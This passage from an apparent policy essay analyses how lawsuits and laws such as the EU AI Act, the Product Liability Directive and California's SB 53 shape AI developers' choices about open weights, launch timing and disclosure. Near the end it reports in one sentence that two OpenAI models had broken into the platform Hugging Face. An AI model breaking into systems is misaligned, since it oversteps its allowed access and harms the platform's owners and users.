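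Public promises carry a similar risk. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it described harmful products as safe. The states also accuse it of testing too little between releases and of breaking a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, an accusation that a company can most easily avoid by making no pledge.

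Monitoring users creates the same difficulty after launch. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI in April 2026 because it had flagged the attacker's account for violent content but had not told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is easier to make for a company that reviews fewer conversations, unless courts decide that a developer of OpenAI's size has a duty to review them.

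## Open weights or hosted access

OpenAI could flag the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account because the conversations took place on its servers. If the attacker had run a downloaded model at home, its developer could not have seen the conversations or intervened. This difference in control affects most claims against a developer, but it favours open weights in some cases and hosted access in others.

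### The legal differences

| Question | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who distributes copies of the model? | Nobody, while it stays on the developer's servers | The developer, download sites and anyone who passes the file on |
| Can the developer add filters later? | Yes, for every user at once | Only to new versions, which users can ignore |
| Can the developer recall the model? | Yes | No |
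| Who holds usage records? | The developer | Whoever runs the model, if they keep any |
| Whom do claimants sue over a user's act? | Usually the developer | More often the user, or the business running the model |

Whether a developer distributes a model matters because copyright owners control who may distribute copies of their works. People who download the weights receive any protected works the model contains, while users of a hosted model receive only its answers.

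A host can update its filters after launch (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*), but a developer can't add them to weights that people have already downloaded. ByteDance restricted Seedance within three days, but if it had published the weights, copies of the unrestricted version could still be generating videos of SpongeBob. A developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this helps only where people who built on the old version adopt the new one.

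A company awaiting an important ruling can host its model first and decide later whether to release the weights. This costs less than the waiting described earlier because the company earns money from the hosted version in the meantime.

Usage records can help either side in a lawsuit. OpenAI cited its records in its defence against the Raines, while the Tumbler Ridge families are using the account OpenAI flagged as evidence against the company. A company that only publishes weights can't defend itself with usage records, but nobody can accuse it of ignoring a warning in them.

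### GEMA v. OpenAI

Publishing weights is riskiest for a developer if the weights count as copies of the works it trained on. Courts paid little attention to this question until November 2025, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). That month, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart.

GEMA, the royalty society, brought the Munich case over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on them. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, it gave recognisable versions of the lyrics without a web search.

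In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich regional court (LG München I) found that the model must have memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for it to have produced them by chance. Under German and EU law, a copy is any physical record from which people can perceive the work, even if they need technical equipment to do so. The court held that a model can contain a copy even though it stores only probabilities, just as an MP3 file is a copy even though it leaves out part of the recording. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were.

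OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court agreed that the exception covers assembling the training data, but held that it doesn't cover storing whole lyrics in the finished model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) therefore concludes that the exception still permits training that doesn't lead to memorisation.

Some critics doubt the evidence because GEMA's lawyers told some of the assistants being tested that they were experts who knew every lyric. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* also objects that the court relied on selected screenshots. The first objection is weak, because telling a model it is an expert won't make it recite a long text it hasn't learned. OpenAI tried to show that users can provoke such output. It composed a riddle of 13 questions whose answers formed lines from two of the songs.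 The court thought this supported GEMA, because GEMA had obtained the lyrics with simpler prompts.

The judges ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and output, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. They also held it liable for damages, but the amount has not yet been determined. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order covers storage on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending before the higher regional court in Munich.

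### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training its downloadable image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025).

*Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes the remaining copyright claim, which concerned importing the model into Britain and distributing it there. British law restricts commercial dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy, even if they contained no photograph, because Stability AI had copied photographs to make them.

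Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a computer file, but held that it must contain a copy to be an infringing article, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. She wrote that Stable Diffusion's weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

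The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA's lawyers had extracted particular lyrics from the model, whereas Getty's argument didn't depend on recovering any photograph from the weights. It could be true both that OpenAI's models memorised nine famous songs that appear all over the web and that Stable Diffusion memorised none of Getty's pictures. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), which the Munich court cited, argues that a model is a copy of the works it has memorised but that not all learning is memorisation.

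Smith allowed Getty to appeal on this point but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on the trade mark claim it had lost, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in November 2026.

### What the rulings mean for publishing weights

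In Germany, publishing a model that has memorised protected works now looks riskier than hosting it. The Munich court held that a copy exists even if perceiving the work would require full access to the model's parameters. A filter can therefore stop a chatbot from outputting a lyric without removing the copy. A host can add the filter, move the model to servers outside Germany and eventually retire it. OpenAI has retired both models in the case from ChatGPT. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this for copies already in Germany, and every new download there creates another copy.

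But moving the servers may not be enough. In July 2026 the same court ordered a company to stop copying GEMA's songs in the United States to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026).

A better response is to reduce memorisation before launch. The Munich judges noted that researchers suspect repetition in the training data as a cause, so removing duplicates should help. Developers who publish weights have a stronger reason to do this because outsiders can check for memorisation that might never be discovered in a hosted model. In 2025 Cooper and other researchers found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, which they could measure in detail because Meta had published the weights.

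British law is more favourable to developers for now. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* concludes that a company can import a model trained abroad without secondary infringement if the weights don't store the works. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* warns that if Getty wins its appeal, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could itself be an infringing copy. That would harm developers that publish weights most, because a company that hosts its model on foreign servers arguably imports nothing into Britain. A Getty victory might therefore persuade developers to stop offering downloads there without changing their training data.

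American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases.) Filters on a hosted model might help its developer under such a test, because they make extraction harder. A developer that publishes its weights would have to assume that users can turn the filters off.

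The EU's Court of Justice is considering some of the same questions in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. On 3 November 2026 its adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, suggested that the exception for data mining generally permits training (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). In his view, a chatbot's provider would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it hadn't taken credible and effective measures against them. A company that hosts a model can take such measures, but a business that runs downloaded weights as a chatbot would presumably need its own.

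The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) doesn't bind the court. It also calls the training questions hypothetical in this case and describes some of the views on them as provisional. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could leave Europe with AI that foreign multinationals offer only as a service.

### Licences that exclude regions

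Some developers publish their weights but refuse permission to use them in certain places. Meta's September 2024 terms for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 state that the usual rights "are not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU, or a company with its main place of business there. Meta made an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so a French start-up's customers can use an American app built on them, even though the start-up can't build one itself. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* reported in 2024 that Llama 4 would carry the same exclusion, and it did when Meta published it in April 2025.

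Tencent, the Chinese internet company, excludes more countries. The licence for several of its Hunyuan models "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". It also forbids using or displaying the models' output there. Huawei requires users of its openPangu models to promise not to download, run or modify them in the EU, directly or indirectly.

Under Meta's terms, an engineer who lives in Paris can't use the models even on a business trip to Singapore. Under Huawei's, the same engineer could use openPangu in Singapore but not in Paris.

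Neither Chinese company gives a reason in its licence, so any legal cause is an inference. The AI Act can't explain why Tencent excludes Britain, which has no equivalent law. All three places Tencent excludes have strict data protection laws, so privacy is a better guess, though Tencent may have had a different concern in each.

A licence can't stop a download because it only sets conditions for using a file. The file works the same way in Paris as in Singapore. A download site can require visitors to state where they live, but they can lie, and anyone who already has the weights can upload them somewhere without that requirement. Enforcing the licence afterwards isn't much easier. Özcan and colleagues give the example of the alleged use of Llama for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

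Excluding a region can still be useful to the developer. Large European companies have lawyers who read licences, and most won't build a product on a model they aren't licensed to use. The exclusion also affects who must comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider. It would then take on the developer's duties for a model it didn't train and may know little about.

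As with Meta's voice features in Illinois, the exclusion does not protect people whose data was used for training. It also mainly deters careful users, since people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be put off by its licence.

### Italy's ban on DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek's model weights remained freely available, including on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

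The ban removed much of the privacy risk, which was the regulator's main concern, although CEPS treats the model's continued use as evidence that European law has no way to deal with a downloadable file. The DeepSeek app sent people's conversations to servers in China, while someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. The ban did not address any personal data in the training set.

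Few people own a computer that can run DeepSeek's largest model, so most Italians who wanted it would have had to use a version hosted by another company. Microsoft had begun offering the model on its cloud service the day before the order. A host like Microsoft has offices and assets in Europe, so regulators can hold it to account much more easily than DeepSeek. Open weights can therefore shift responsibility from a developer that regulators can't reach to a host that they can.

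Regulators have more influence over a developer that wants to stay in the market, as OpenAI did when Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023. DeepSeek had less reason to cooperate, because Italians could still use its model without the app.

CEPS suggests regulating sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people get model weights. A site could block a model in Italy within hours. Determined users would find another copy, but businesses would probably look for a different model. Blocking would therefore work best where the risk comes from ordinary commercial use.

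### Exemptions for open-source developers

The AI Act imposes fewer duties on developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They needn't prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU needn't appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. This division is sensible because anyone can examine published weights but can't recover the full list of training data from them.

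The most capable models lose the exemption because it doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have all the duties, whatever the model's licence. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because the models are hard to monitor afterwards.

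A company also can't claim the exemption just by calling its model open, because the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict who may use the model. Llama's licence doesn't qualify, since it requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. A licence that excludes Europeans wouldn't qualify either.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a separate exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries and some other losses from defective products, even if they were careful. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

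A student who publishes a small model as a hobby should be exempt from liability for its defects. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, because a court may well consider that commercial. The student's exemption does not extend to manufacturers who use the model. If a toy manufacturer builds it into a talking doll and a defect in the model injures a child, the manufacturer is liable.

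Hosting can extend a company's liability under the directive. A manufacturer usually isn't liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. A company that hosts its own model keeps that control, so it can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A developer that published its weights and then stopped updating them could argue that its control had ended.

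### Do lawsuits favour hosting or publishing?

One view is that lawsuits push developers towards hosted access because a host can correct its mistakes. The opposite view is that lawsuits encourage open release because responsibility passes to users.

A developer remains responsible for what it did during training, so open release gives it little legal advantage against copyright claims about training. If it copied books or recordings without permission, the copyright owners can sue it whether it hosts the model or gives it away. Publishing the weights also makes some of these claims easier to prove, as the Harry Potter finding shows.

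Courts have given different reasons for holding companies responsible for their models' output. The Munich judges held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because it controlled the model, unless a user had deliberately provoked the result. This reasoning suggests that a bar owner who ran a downloaded model as a karaoke assistant would be responsible for the lyrics it produced. In London, some images made by Stable Diffusion carried imitations of Getty's watermark, which infringed Getty's trade marks. The judge held Stability AI responsible rather than the user because the company controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. A developer chooses its training data whether or not it hosts the model, so publishing the weights would be a poor defence against this argument.

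Injury claims are the ones most likely to fall on another company when a developer publishes only a model's weights. The families suing Character.AI and OpenAI object largely to the design of an app, such as its lack of age checks. If another company builds an app on published weights, that company designs the app and would be the more natural defendant.

The ability to correct a model can therefore increase a developer's liability as well as reduce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty model causes $10 million of injuries a month. If the developer hosts the model, it finds and fixes the fault after three months, when the injuries total $30 million. If it publishes the weights instead, old copies stay in use for two years and cause $240 million of injuries. A court might hold the developer responsible for half the injuries from the hosted model, or $15 million, but only 5% of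 those from the published weights, or $12 million. Open release would then be cheaper for the developer, although it causes eight times as much harm. It would become more expensive if the developer's share of responsibility for those injuries rose above 6.25%.

In practice, the published version might have fewer users, or others might fix it. But the example shows why both views can be right about a company's costs, while only hosting lets the developer stop the harm.

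Companies' actions don't fit either view very well. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models while it was defending copyright suits by GEMA, the *New York Times* and many others. The suits evidently didn't prevent an open release, though OpenAI kept its best models hosted. Safety concerns didn't prevent it either. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's own tests the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons, and that OpenAI concluded that releasing the larger model could add new biological risks. Other open models had comparable scores at the time.

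### Meta's move towards closed models

Meta was the leading American advocate of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing Llama didn't undermine Meta's revenue because the company didn't sell access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights.

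Meta says it is being more selective for safety reasons, which is plausible, but it also has strong commercial reasons. It now spends more than $100 billion a year, largely on AI infrastructure, so the income it could earn from selling access matters more than it did in 2024. Competitors can also study and build on published weights, which helps them catch up with the company that paid for the training.

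Lawsuits are a weaker explanation. In June 2025, a month before Zuckerberg's change of tone, Meta won the main copyright case over Llama's training. Lemley and Cooper note that the judge found fair use but stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to their market. The judge also rejected the claim that the model itself was an infringing adaptation of their books. If fear of copyright claims had been Meta's main reason for closing its models, it would more likely have closed them before that ruling.

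Legal exposure seems to have affected where Meta chose hosting over publishing. It launched its hosted assistant in the EU in March 2025, and about two weeks later it published Llama 4 under terms that excluded European developers. Meta could still change or withdraw the assistant because it ran on Meta's own servers, whereas European companies would have run the Llama 4 weights on theirs.

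## Statutory deadlines and the timing of launches

Some laws treat a model differently depending on whether it was released before or after a deadline. Companies know most of these deadlines long in advance. They can hurry a model out before the deadline, hold it back until afterwards, or present a new model as an update of an old one.

Launching before a deadline makes sense when a transitional rule gives products already on the market more time to comply or exempts them altogether. Waiting makes sense when official guidance is on its way or legislators may relax the rules. Relabelling a new model as an update helps if the update inherits the old product's extra time. A rush can cut testing short, and relabelling does not change the product, so a deadline can affect a launch without making the model safer.

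### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act gives different amounts of extra time to different products. The dates below follow its amended text in *Article 111* and *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Type of product | Rules apply to new products from | Products already on the market by then |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, sound or video, which must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 December 2026 |
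| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

A general-purpose model that reached the EU market in July 2025 has two years longer to comply than one that reached it that August. Developers replace their models so quickly that this extra time often amounts to an exemption. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after launching it.

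The duties for general-purpose models began a year before the European Commission could enforce them, because Article 113 delayed Article 101, which covers fines. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* argued that most of the investigatory powers had no early start date either, though many reports assumed that investigations could start in 2025. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) confirms that the Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

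A company with annual turnover of $100 billion would face a maximum fine of $3 billion. The chance of paying it may be small, however, because the unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Launching shortly before 2 August 2026 brought a much smaller advantage than launching shortly before 2 August 2025. The duties for general-purpose models already applied, and a company still ignoring them after 2 August 2026 could be fined regardless of when it had launched. Only the marking rule, which requires machine-readable labels on generated content, gave companies a reason to hurry, and launching before the deadline gained them just four more months to comply.

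The Act's newest prohibition gives existing products no extra time. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends the ban to general image generators if users can foreseeably make such material with them and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Launching early doesn't exempt a product, so a developer without such precautions has to add them or leave the EU market.

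### The postponed high-risk rules

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to start. The EU institutions had reached a political agreement on 7 May, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) records, but companies could not rely on it until it became law. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved the money that others had spent on compliance they would not need for another 16 months.

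The postponement also exempts more products permanently. Under the old wording, a high-risk system was exempt only if it was on the market before 2 August 2026. The new wording moves that cut-off to the day the rules start. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but now it may never have to unless its developer changes the design significantly or intends it for public authorities. For AI in regulated products, the cut-off is now two years later.

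The European Parliament and Council explain that a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. Under this exemption, a manufacturer could sell one device in July 2028 and thousands more in later years. It would also have a reason not to improve the device, because a significant redesign ends the exemption even if it makes the device safer. Software developers benefit less because they update their products often, but they will have a reason to describe each change as insignificant.

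### Whether GPT-5 was a new model

VasuGPT's newsletter article *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* (1 August 2025) speculated that OpenAI was hurrying to release the model before the AI Act's duties began. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duties began.

OpenAI had little reason to rush its launch. If complying cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), launching a week earlier would have saved $10 million over two years, far less than a badly flawed flagship model could cost the company.

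Euractiv reported in August 2025 that OpenAI appeared to have launched GPT-5 without the training data summary required by the EU AI Act, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* made the same complaint about GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models.

For GPT-5, the complaint depends on whether it was legally a new model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that is decided by how the developer made the model, not how it advertised it. OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 as a new model, and its "most intelligent" yet, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its new generative AI model*, therefore doesn't settle the question. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from most of its data, and anything the same developer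 later builds on that run counts as the same model.

If OpenAI built GPT-5 on the pre-training run of a model already on the EU market, it could claim to have until August 2027 to comply. If it used a new run, the duties applied on launch day. Outsiders can't easily tell which it did, and the Commission had no power to fine anyone at the time, so nobody had to settle the question.

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* describes the simple cases, in which the original and modified models were both released before the deadline or both after it. The hard case is a model released before the deadline and modified after it. Under the guidelines, a developer that wants the extra time can keep building on an old pre-training run, which is a technical decision, not only a labelling one.

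A version number does not reliably show whether a model is new or a modification of an earlier one. GPT-5.2 sounds like an update, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) declares that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) declares the same of GPT-5.5. OpenAI dated the GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026 and the GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026, just before fines became possible. GPT-5.2 had been available since December 2025, so the enforcement date apparently hurried the summaries rather than that model's launch.

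### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. A developer that launches on 8 December may have a better defence than one that launches on 10 December. The difference matters more because the EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, as Chambers notes.

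The date is easier to apply to a toaster, which changes little after sale, than to a hosted chatbot, which changes every few weeks. Under the directive, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market when the modification happens, even if the change comes through a software update or the system's own continuous learning. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

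Suppose a company launches a chatbot in November 2026, gives it a lasting memory of users' personal details in February 2027, and faces a claim over an injury in March. The company would argue that memory was a minor addition and that the old law applies. The injured person would argue that memory made the chatbot a different and more dangerous product. Both would need to know which version the person was using, and the company holds those records.

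A developer that often makes large changes to its models therefore gains only a short-lived advantage by launching before the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 22 days before the deadline, but the timing alone is no reason to suspect a legal motive.

The rule also gives a company a reason to list many possible changes in its first risk assessment, since a change it foresaw may not count as substantial. That could be useful if the company studies those changes before launch, but a long list of vague possibilities might give it the same legal protection.

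### California, New York and the White House accord

American deadlines give companies less reason to rush. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires a report on each new frontier model, meaning one of the models trained with the most computing power, by the time the developer deploys it. A substantially modified version of an old model needs a report too, so a developer can't avoid one by calling a major upgrade an update. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

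*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares RAISE and SB 53. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 sets different periods depending on severity. Legislators in both states considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used any. A newer Illinois law, S.B. 315, requires outside evaluation.

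In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company could avoid such an accusation by promising less, as with the broken pledge alleged in the states' suit against OpenAI.

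The White House has also set deadlines, through a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply to the companies rather than to particular models, so a company gains no extra time by launching a model before them. An auditor might still affect launches later in 2027, depending on how much access the companies allow.

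### Launches around the two August deadlines

If transitional rules affect launch dates, releases should cluster just before a deadline that rewards early launches. The table shows major launches by leading American developers in the eight weeks on either side of 2 August in 2025 and 2026.

| Period | Launches |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks before 2 August 2025 | OpenAI's o3-pro (10 June), the final version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June), xAI's Grok 4 (9 July), Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) |
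| Eight weeks after | OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (both 5 August), GPT-5 (7 August), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (26 August), xAI's Grok 4 Fast (19 September) |
| Eight weeks before 2 August 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) |
| Eight weeks after | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |

In 2025, four launches came before the deadline and five after it. Three of those five launched within three days of each other, in what Everyday AI (2025) called one of the busiest AI weeks in a while. MBHB's *AI News Roundup* (2025) led with OpenAI's two releases.

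Developers released these models just after the deadline instead of rushing to beat it, and any model that counted as new missed the extra two years by less than a week. Waiting for the deadline doesn't explain the cluster either, because the law gave developers nothing for waiting. Competition is a more likely explanation, since developers don't want a rival to have the public's attention to itself.

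Deep Think, which Google released the day before the deadline, best fits the idea that companies rushed to launch before it. But Gemini 2.5 was already on the market, so Google could probably have released Deep Think a week later and still treated it as part of the same model. Anthropic could have made a similar argument for Opus 4.1, an upgrade of a model it had released in May.

The 2026 entries are certainly incomplete. At the average pace in GovAI's data, the four companies it covers would release about seven models in eight weeks. The summer of 2026 was also unusual for reasons unrelated to European deadlines. The US government's order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety tests. Gao reports that OpenAI had also confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

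Even a complete list would be too short to settle the matter. If chance alone determined whether each of 14 launches fell before or after a deadline, the split would be at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. That calculation assumes that launch dates are independent, but companies watch each other closely, so uneven splits should be more common. Changing which launches count as major could also easily change the result.

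A better test would compare the European and American launch dates of the same model, because a European deadline should affect the European date more. GovAI made a comparison of this kind and found no clear effect of the AI Act. Such a comparison would not detect a company that rushed a model out everywhere at once, but there is little sign of that in the 2025 dates.

### Proof of compliance at launch

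Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require a developer to get a regulator's approval before launching a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's original announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), developers must meet the transparency and copyright duties when they place a model on the market. The Commission's statement of 31 July 2026 again listed duties without mentioning prior approval, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

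Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. But the Act doesn't oblige a developer to wait for the result. The voluntary code of practice comes closest to requiring proof at launch. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give the AI Office a report on a high-risk model's dangers by the time they release it, with a short extension in some cases.

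The marking rule comes closer to making launch depend on compliance, because a generator new to the EU market must label its output from the first day. Gao cites advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis that companies relying on the four extra months should document why they qualify. To show that they comply, these companies need evidence of when their generator launched.

The US government briefly considered a stricter approach. After Anthropic gave a small group access to Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying a process under which powerful models would be released "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the June order only set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models.

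On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed that developers take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that much of this has been EU law since August 2025, when developers of the most capable models became responsible for testing them, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The AI Act does require testing, but CSIS points out that it doesn't require outside evaluators. Amodei's proposal therefore goes further than the Act on independent checks, although Anthropic has only promised to have them and has no legal duty to do so.

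## What companies disclose when disclosure can be used in court

When laws require developers to document their models, claimants can quote those documents in court. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish less, keep fewer records, or have its lawyers supervise sensitive work.

### Discovery and legal privilege

Before an American civil trial, each side can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and chat messages, and to question the other's employees under oath. German courts allow far less of this, which helps explain why GEMA relied on prompting ChatGPT to prove its case against OpenAI.

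Legal privilege is the main exception. It lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks legal advice, and a related rule covers material it prepared for an expected lawsuit. Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If an engineer emails a company lawyer that a model learned from pirated books, claimants can't demand the email, but they can ask the engineer under oath where the books came from. For a safety report to be privileged, the company generally has to show that it wanted the report mainly for legal advice, so copying in a lawyer isn't enough.

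Companies may delete old records, but once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, they must preserve relevant evidence. A judge can penalise them for destroying it, though penalties are far from certain. In an August 2024 ruling on Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company for letting employees' chats disappear after 24 hours and for training staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, but imposed no sanctions.

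### Lawsuits and training data

Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model listed the model's training sources, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In July of that year, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta and cited the list in their complaint. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, Meta could have owed nearly $150 million in damages for Books3 alone, though only works registered in time would count.

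Meta published its Llama 2 paper eleven days after the suit and described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The suit probably came too late to change the paper. But other authors had already sued OpenAI, and artists had sued Stability AI, so Meta could see that a detailed list might lead to a lawsuit. The narrators in *Marin v. Meta* have since used Meta's descriptions of its training audio in the same way.

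The research group EleutherAI compiled the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3, and in 2025 it released a successor made only of openly licensed and public domain text. *The Common Pile v0.1*, which announced the new dataset, argues that lawsuits "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but have drastically reduced transparency across the industry. EleutherAI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed much more about their data between 2020 and 2022 than they have since. Researchers at some companies also told EleutherAI that lawsuits were the reason they couldn't publish work on data.

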